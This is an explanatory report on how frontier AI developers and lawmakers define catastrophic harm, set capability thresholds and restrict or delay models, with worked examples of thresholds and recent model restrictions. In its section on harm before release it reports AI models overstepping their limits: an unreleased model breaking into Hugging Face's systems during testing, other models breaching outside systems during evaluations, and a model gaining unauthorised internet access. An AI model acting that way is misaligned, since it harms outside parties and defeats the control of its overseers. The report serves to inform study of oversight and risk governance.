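# Catastrophic harms that AI developers cite when they restrict their models, and how those harms are estimated

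## How a feared harm becomes a restriction on a model

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They publish safety frameworks, policies in which a developer names the catastrophes it tracks, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, and sets out what it will do when a model becomes capable of contributing to one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of them describe capabilities that would call for new protections, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

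Developers' safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment described in a 2024 primer. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. People who disagree about whether a dangerous model is coming soon can still agree on what should happen if one arrives. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect that September (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed with a trial framework on 18 December, according to AGORA's database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. These promises were voluntary until legislators began turning them into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, require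 companies to mitigate catastrophic risks (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The California law also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. By November California was suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

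### From harm to decision

Developers usually start with a feared harm, develop a threat model, set a capability threshold, test the model against it, choose safeguards, judge the remaining risk and decide how to proceed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step, so it serves as the example here.

OpenAI first limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A figure like this is a harm threshold, meaning the number of deaths or injuries, or the sum of money, above which an event counts as severe or catastrophic under a policy or law. The threshold doesn't show how likely such an event is, just as a road authority's rule that a crash is major if five or more people die doesn't show how many major crashes to expect next year. Severity and likelihood are easy to confuse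 here, because an announcement that a model falls under a policy on mass death sounds a lot like a forecast of mass death.

An expected loss combines size and likelihood by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. A house with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $300,000 fire and a 1-in-50 chance of a $5,000 burst pipe has an expected loss of $300 plus $100, or $400 a year. Anterola and colleagues propose the same arithmetic for AI misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm per success, then subtract the harm attackers would have caused without AI. Developers mostly do not set their limits this way. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes companies' risk thresholds as often implicit, so outsiders have to infer them from what a company did, such as restricting access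 or delaying a launch.

In practice, the harm threshold helps determine which dangers get onto the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles them under other policies. For a danger to be on the main list, OpenAI also requires a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the capability involved. The outcome must have been impossible to bring about with the tools of about 2021, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list despite their severity, and one reason OpenAI gives is that outsiders cannot fully study their development without classified information.

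For each danger on the main list, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how a model's capability could lead to harm and names the actor, the steps and the result. In its main biological case, the actor is a novice with basic technical training and no support from a state laboratory. The steps run from the first idea to the release of a known biological agent. The result is that such attacks become more likely and more frequent, though OpenAI does not quantify the increase.

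Developers then use the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes something a model can do that would require stronger safeguards or a halt. This method is useful because developers can test a model's capabilities before any harm occurs. OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too.

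Many of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with the tools already available. The same model can give a novice more uplift than an expert. OpenAI's High level for biology is based on uplift to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Companies set their thresholds at different points and define them in different terms. Google DeepMind ties its cyber threshold to additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI ties its own to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

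OpenAI then tests the model with automated evaluations, whose pass marks it sets in advance, and can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would look for a way round the refusals. Even so, it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The tests are also indirect, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some can help to rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold merely because it could not rule that out, so a restriction does not always mean that a model showed a dangerous ability.

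If a model crosses the developer's threshold, the developer chooses safeguards. OpenAI plans for malicious users and for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It handles malicious users with refusals, monitoring and vetting, and misaligned models with oversight and by cutting off their means to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers at this stage commonly require either an analysis of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, or a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

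OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Company leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. In its more recent document, OpenAI commits to considering both the scale and the probability of harm, and to holding a model back if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The passage on accepting risk contains no figure for what is acceptable, so weighing the probability is a matter of judgement.

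The group also looks at what other companies have released to judge a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other models and tools already pose. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its protections stay stronger than the rival's. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, each release justifies weaker safeguards on the next, which is presumably why OpenAI added the last condition.

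### Kinds of restriction

A deployment restriction is any limit on who may use a model or for what, inside or outside the company. A pause in training comes earlier and is strictly a limit on development, but developers use it for the same reasons. Roughly in the order in which a model would meet them, the main kinds are:

- A pause in training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Not every pause follows an accident. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said that it had decided this independently of any safety incident, as relayed in InfoCom's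 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).
- Limits on use by the company's own staff. OpenAI stopped its researchers from running frontier models on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume after checking them individually.
- Access for selected users. xAI, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), argues that a model with high risk of cyber misuse may still be worth giving to trusted parties if it helps defenders more than attackers.
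- Blocked functions. The model is open to everyone but refuses certain requests, and separate programs scan prompts and answers for anything it missed. xAI's target is for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.
- Delayed release, while the developer finishes its safeguards or gathers more evidence.
- Non-release. From outside, this looks the same as a long delay until the company announces one or the other.

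The choice of release conditions matters because the harm a model can do depends on who can reach it as well as on what it can do. Anterola and colleagues include access in their calculation as a multiplier. Access through a public online service counts as 1, and vetted access counts as less. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can count as more than 1, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its refusals. They present these values as illustrations rather than measurements, and they rate the evidence on how well release conditions work as the weakest part of their calculation.

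### Harm before release

The simplest reason to restrict a model that the public cannot use is that someone could steal it. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse, so in its worked example a developer may not even store a dangerous model until the developer can protect it. A malicious employee could also misuse the model without stealing anything.

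The model can also do damage itself. Developers train and test current systems by giving them tools and letting them carry out long tasks, so a model may have the means to attack a computer before any customer uses it. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached outside systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, got limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

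According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, it keeps models in sealed environments with no live internet connection. Once staff start using a model for practical work, the model may have access to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI can then no longer seal it off, and relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security.

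How far a framework binds a company at this stage is open to dispute. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that outside safety experts accused the company of skipping these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown it could. The framework mentions that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so the text partly supports each side.

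The Critical level has been even harder to apply as written. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, and the company expected to revise the framework before any model reached it. By August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model was at or near the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Axios reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation two weeks later in *Path to Astra*.

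## The numbers that define a catastrophe

Most numerical harm thresholds for AI fall into two groups. The first developers to publish a threshold set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. American legislators later settled on around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI now maintains two documents, one for each type of threshold.

### The developers' own figures

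In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as the risk of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only direct damage and excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. It also warned that the worst catastrophes could go well beyond these numbers. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the same dollar figure but didn't specify a number of people, referring instead to "severe harm or death of many individuals". OpenAI's current definition of severe harm, from April 2025, replaced "many individuals" with thousands.

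That definition may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November, so the April 2025 figures appear to stand. OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing threshold on 1 September, and its *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

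Anthropic no longer uses numbers to define a catastrophe. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". These suggest something much larger than the 2023 figures, but it's hard to be sure, because one could argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, also destabilised global systems. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

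The missing number matters more than it would have a year earlier, because Anthropic has since written the word "catastrophic" into a capability threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crossed the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The equivalent threshold in version 3.1 covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so anyone applying it has to decide how many deaths that means. The policy gives one historical comparison, COVID-19, in the next threshold up, which covers new kinds of weapon with the potential for damage far beyond that pandemic. The lower threshold is presumably somewhere below that level, but Anthropic doesn't say where.

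xAI's framework of August 2025 concentrates on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to harm "at severe scale" but gives no number, and neither do the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, while Microsoft and Amazon write of large or severe risks to public safety. Any of these companies that counts as a large developer under California's law must still assess its models against that law's figures.

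### The legal definitions

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill didn't specify how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

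Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, supplied both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

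- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 determines which risks a developer has to plan for. The threshold for reporting accidents is much lower, since a loss of control that injures even one person counts as a critical safety incident.

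OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded differently from the law. It refers to a model that materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident, and doesn't mention serious injury. The omission may have no effect, because OpenAI gives this as one example within a wider category of severe harm and the statute binds the company regardless. OpenAI also notes that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. That framework requires at least 20 times as many deaths, or at least 100 times as much financial loss.

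New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned the act with California's definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the casualty threshold to 50 people.

The European Union has no equivalent figure. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This is why OpenAI's newer document includes manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its older framework.

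In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could act, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

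The draft borrows California's figures, which oblige developers to plan for disasters at least that large, and uses them to set when officials could step in. A low threshold therefore makes more work for developers in California, but under the draft it would give the government more power. Anthropic could have asked for its own old figure of thousands of deaths, which would have restricted the government much more. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* nonetheless describes $1 billion and 50 people as high standards, and points out that the draft comes from a company the law would regulate.

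The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than either number. Someone could use a model released today to prepare a biological attack over the following year, and nobody would know on release day whether such a person existed. Officials could probably show a judge that the risk was foreseeable, but showing that it was imminent would be much harder. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives that would also let the government halt dangerous deployments.

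| Document | People | Money | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 1.0 (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Direct damage that would not have happened without the model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Severe harm or death of many individuals | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Includes existential risk |
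| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Five further criteria before OpenAI tracks a danger |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.1 (2026) | No number | No number | "Plain meaning" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 fatalities | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident; material contribution |
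| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon (2025) | No number | No number | Capabilities or outcomes described in words |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | Listed weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, or comparable harm |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; material contribution; listed conduct |
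| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Listed weapons and crimes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No number | No number | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent; three listed dangers |

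### Reasons given for the numbers

The published reasons for these thresholds are limited. OpenAI's 2025 framework explains in one sentence that a high bar is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023. It wanted these commitments to address the most extreme risks, and had separate programmes for problems such as misinformation and bias. These reasons support a high threshold, but neither company explains why it should be thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. The text of SB 53 gives no basis for its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

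Several of the later figures appear to be copied. OpenAI took its lower pair from the California law, and Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft mirrors that law's language. xAI's pair of 100 deaths and $1 billion matches the pair New York's legislature had passed two months earlier. Finding the same number in four or five documents is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked it out independently.

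### The implied exchange rate

Each of these definitions has one threshold for harm to people and another for monetary damage. Dividing the monetary threshold by the number of deaths gives $20 million per death for California ($1 billion over 50 deaths) and $10 million for xAI and the original New York bill. OpenAI's 2025 definition gives $100 million, taking the low end of both phrases ($100 billion over 1,000 deaths). That figure is very loose, because "hundreds of billions" could mean anything up to $999 billion and "thousands" anything up to 9,999, so the ratio could lie anywhere between about $10 million and $1 billion.

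Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's draft argue it lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and "monetise human life". Their complaint about who picks the number is fair, but the one about pricing lives misreads the definition, because an event needs to meet only one of its criteria.

An attack that killed 49 people, seriously injured nobody else and destroyed $990 million of property would not be a catastrophe under the California definition, because it would fall just short of both thresholds and the law doesn't combine deaths with property damage. If the law really valued a life at $20 million, the deaths would add $980 million to the damage, for a total of $1.97 billion, almost twice the damage threshold.

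The ratio shows which threshold an event will reach first as it grows. Take an attack that causes $50 million of damage for every death. Under California's figures, it reaches the damage threshold first, at $1 billion and 20 deaths. Under the low end of OpenAI's 2025 figures, it reaches the death threshold first, at 1,000 deaths and $50 billion of damage. California's death threshold is 20 times lower than OpenAI's low-end figure, and its damage threshold is 100 times lower. The legal thresholds therefore broaden the definition most for cyberattacks, which tend to cause a lot of financial damage and few deaths.

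### What counts towards the total

OpenAI's older framework uses the phrase "economic damage", which is broader than the "damage to, or loss of, property" in SB 53. If a cyberattack stops a port for two weeks, the ruined computers are property damage. The ships that can't unload, the factories waiting for parts and the lost sales are economic damage, and how much of that is also a loss of property is open to legal dispute. In many cyber incidents these wider losses are larger than the damage to equipment, so the choice of phrase alone can determine whether an event meets the threshold for a catastrophe.

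For harm to people, counting injuries matters just as much, because chemical attacks in particular can injure far more people than they kill. A definition that includes serious injuries covers attacks that one based only on deaths would miss. OpenAI's two documents differ on whether to include such injuries. People could also disagree about whether "serious" or "grave" covers someone who spends a night in hospital and recovers.

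SB 53 requires the whole loss to arise from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $10 million each would cost $10 billion, but none of them would come near the threshold. SB 1047 allowed for a series of cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't mention incidents, and its threat models suggest that OpenAI means to include harm that accumulates. At the High level, the danger in cybersecurity is a greater volume of the kinds of attack that already happen, and the danger in biology is that attacks become more frequent as well as more likely. A developer that applied the single-incident rule strictly in its own planning would have to leave out much of this harm.

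The definitions also differ on how closely the model must be tied to the harm. Anthropic's 2023 wording covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have been possible otherwise. Read literally, this fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which is largely about people misusing a model, because a terrorist who follows a model's advice causes the harm more directly than the model does. "Materially contribute", the phrase in SB 53, fits misuse better. If a model solves one hard laboratory problem for a group that did everything else itself, its contribution is arguably material, even if a hired chemist could have solved the problem too. The law doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be, so the first serious case will probably depend on that question.

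### OpenAI's five criteria

To get onto OpenAI's main list, a danger must meet five criteria, not just the harm threshold. The criteria, based partly on Meta's framework, are that the danger be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A danger is net new if people can't bring about the outcome without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

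Known pathogens count as net new, even though state laboratories have been able to make biological weapons for decades, because a novice could not have made them. An existing type of cyberattack can also be net new if a model makes it cheap enough to launch ten thousand times. The baseline stays fixed at 2021, so help still counts as new even if a rival's model offers it. Anthropic took the same precaution in 2023, when it left other companies' language models out of its baseline so that developers couldn't use one another's models as an excuse. SB 53 has a similar rule, exempting information that is publicly available elsewhere only if the other source isn't an AI model of the same general kind.

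The second criterion is the most questionable. How easily a company can measure a danger doesn't affect how many people it might kill, so a serious risk could stay off the main list simply because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a secondary list of research categories, where it studies dangers that fail one or more of the criteria. It also applies the criteria somewhat flexibly. AI self-improvement, meaning a model that speeds up the research behind its own successors, is on the main list, although faster research doesn't kill anyone by itself. OpenAI justifies including it as "potentially irremediable", with severe consequences that are hard to predict. Including it is probably the right decision, but this justification is a looser test than the written criteria.

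### Hard cases

None of the events below involved a frontier model. The table shows whether each would have qualified as a catastrophe if a frontier model had played a part in it.

| Event | OpenAI's 2025 framework | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | No | Borderline |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Only if the model ran the attack |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | Probably not |
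| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes, if the model helped to create or release it |
| Slow loss of jobs | Large enough, but fails the fifth criterion | No |

In Tokyo, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five underground trains, killing 14 people, severely injuring around 50 and leaving roughly 1,000 others with temporary trouble seeing. The death toll is well below the threshold of 50 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts only fatalities. Adding the serious injuries brings the total slightly above California's threshold, or far above it if temporary loss of vision counts as serious. The cult had killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier, but those deaths wouldn't be added to the total because that was a separate incident. OpenAI's older framework requires thousands of dead or gravely injured for "severe harm", so a novice who used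 a model to repeat the Tokyo attack would not reach that threshold on any of these counts.

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, wiped computers and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, which is ten times California's figure and at most a tenth of OpenAI's. Much of the loss was interrupted business, but the attack might have destroyed enough equipment and data to meet SB 53's property requirement. The conduct requirement is harder to meet, because SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model itself carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If officers had asked a model to write the code, checked it and released it themselves, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions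 for such an attack.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One insurer put the direct cost to large American companies at $5.4 billion. If an AI agent had written the update and an engineer had approved it, none of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53 would apply, because there was no attack and the agent stayed under control. It's also doubtful whether a computer that works again after a repair counts as damaged property. This gap deserves more attention than it gets, because companies are handing more of their software work to AI agents, and an ordinary mistake by one of them could cost several billion dollars without meeting any of these definitions.

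COVID-19 far exceeds every numerical threshold, with around 15 million excess deaths in its first two years according to the World Health Organization. If a model had given expert-level help in making or releasing such a virus, SB 53 would apply, and the single-incident rule would be met because all the deaths would trace back to one release. OpenAI's fifth criterion fits less neatly, since a pandemic isn't instantaneous and the world developed vaccines within a year. The pandemic still qualifies because millions of people die before any remedy can reach them, and OpenAI gives millions of possible deaths as its reason for the Critical level in biology.

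Unlike the sarin attack, a slow loss of jobs could cause enormous financial losses and still fall outside nearly every definition. If AI systems gradually displaced work worth $300 billion a year in wages, that might well count as economic damage on the scale of OpenAI's figure. But the harm would build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or taxes, so it fails the fifth criterion. Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly excluded broad social processes of this kind. SB 53 excludes it on three separate grounds, because no property is destroyed, no single incident occurs and the model does nothing on the law's list. The European definition could in principle cover it as an effect on society as a whole. Anthropic's "plain meaning" might cover it too, if the losses came fast enough to destabilise whole economies, but none of the capability thresholds in version 3.1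 is about employment.

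## What developers cited when they held models back

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted or delayed several models on safety grounds. The harms they cited were mainly biological attacks, cyberattacks and models acting without permission. None of their announcements includes an estimate of how many people the model might kill or how much damage it might do. In the earliest cases, the companies acted because a model had reached a capability threshold or because they couldn't rule out that it had. In several later cases, they acted for other reasons.

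### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets its two levels separately for each danger on its main list.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, without human help |
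| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

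Only one of these entries includes a number of deaths. OpenAI writes that spreading the ability to create a new agent as severe as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top category "could cause millions of deaths". For Critical cyber capability, it writes that finding and using exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning a person or group acting alone against military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. Both statements describe what might happen once such an ability exists, and OpenAI gives no probability for either. It wrote them more than a year before it had a model at the Critical level.

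### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic and OpenAI both put the burden on showing that a dangerous capability is absent, because a developer that waited for proof of the capability might get that proof from an attack. Anthropic's policy, as the company explained when it released Claude Opus 4, requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. OpenAI's framework is less explicit. It commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and in practice OpenAI has applied those safeguards to models it was unsure about.

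Hospitals similarly isolate a patient with suspected measles before the test result arrives. Isolation is a small burden compared with an outbreak, so a doctor doesn't need to think measles is the most likely diagnosis. But the rule also makes a restriction hard for outsiders to interpret. A company could say "we cannot rule it out" whether it thinks the model has a 5% or a 95% chance of being over the threshold.

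### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first new release to which Anthropic applied the rule. Anthropic's policy at the time required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that reached its lower weapons threshold.

The most direct test was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, one group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search or earlier models.

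Groups this small make it very hard to rule out an effect. If each group has ten people and the scores are about equally spread out in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is almost one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average) in either direction. Even if the trial had found no difference, the model could still have been giving a large advantage. A small trial can show that a model helps a great deal, but it is a poor way to show what the rule requires, which is that the model doesn't help.

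The other tests gave mixed results. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that expert testers noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process of making a weapon, but also that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On short computational biology tasks, the model performed comparably to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers about ten kinds of test, including virology problems and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the uplift that ASL-3 is meant to address. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examine whether tests like these capture the danger of an amateur making a weapon. A graded plan is still far from a weapon because it leaves out all the laboratory work.

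In TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and Anthropic's modelling suggested that this might be possible. He worried that a model could help a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, while COVID-19 killed millions, so these comparisons indicate the kind of harm Kaplan feared but hardly narrow down its size. He gave no probability, and he said that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky.

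Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public anyway. The restrictions were extra systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests on a narrow set of topics, and tighter security for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began building these protections early because it expected a model to come close to the threshold soon. Anthropic considered them suitable against sophisticated attackers without state backing, but admitted that a state could probably still breach them. If later tests showed that the model didn't need ASL-3, Anthropic could return it to the ordinary protections.

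Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025 had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests. Anthropic replied that it had changed its approach in October 2024. The objection is a good one even apart from the broken promise, because outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has ruled out the need for ASL-4 unless it specified in advance which test results would do so.

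### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, OpenAI had already described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and bringing in outside experts as its models approached the High level. It later referred back to this precedent in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

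The Future of Life Institute's July survey listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but for none of the other developers it covered, including OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore probably relying on less direct evidence than Anthropic had been, which makes it even harder to show that a capability is absent. OpenAI feared the novice attack in its threat model, and again gave no figure for it. Customers got the agent at launch, with refusals and monitoring for dangerous biological requests.

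### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In April 2026 it gave access to a limited group of organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The main worry was now cyberattacks. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the model to dangers for finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

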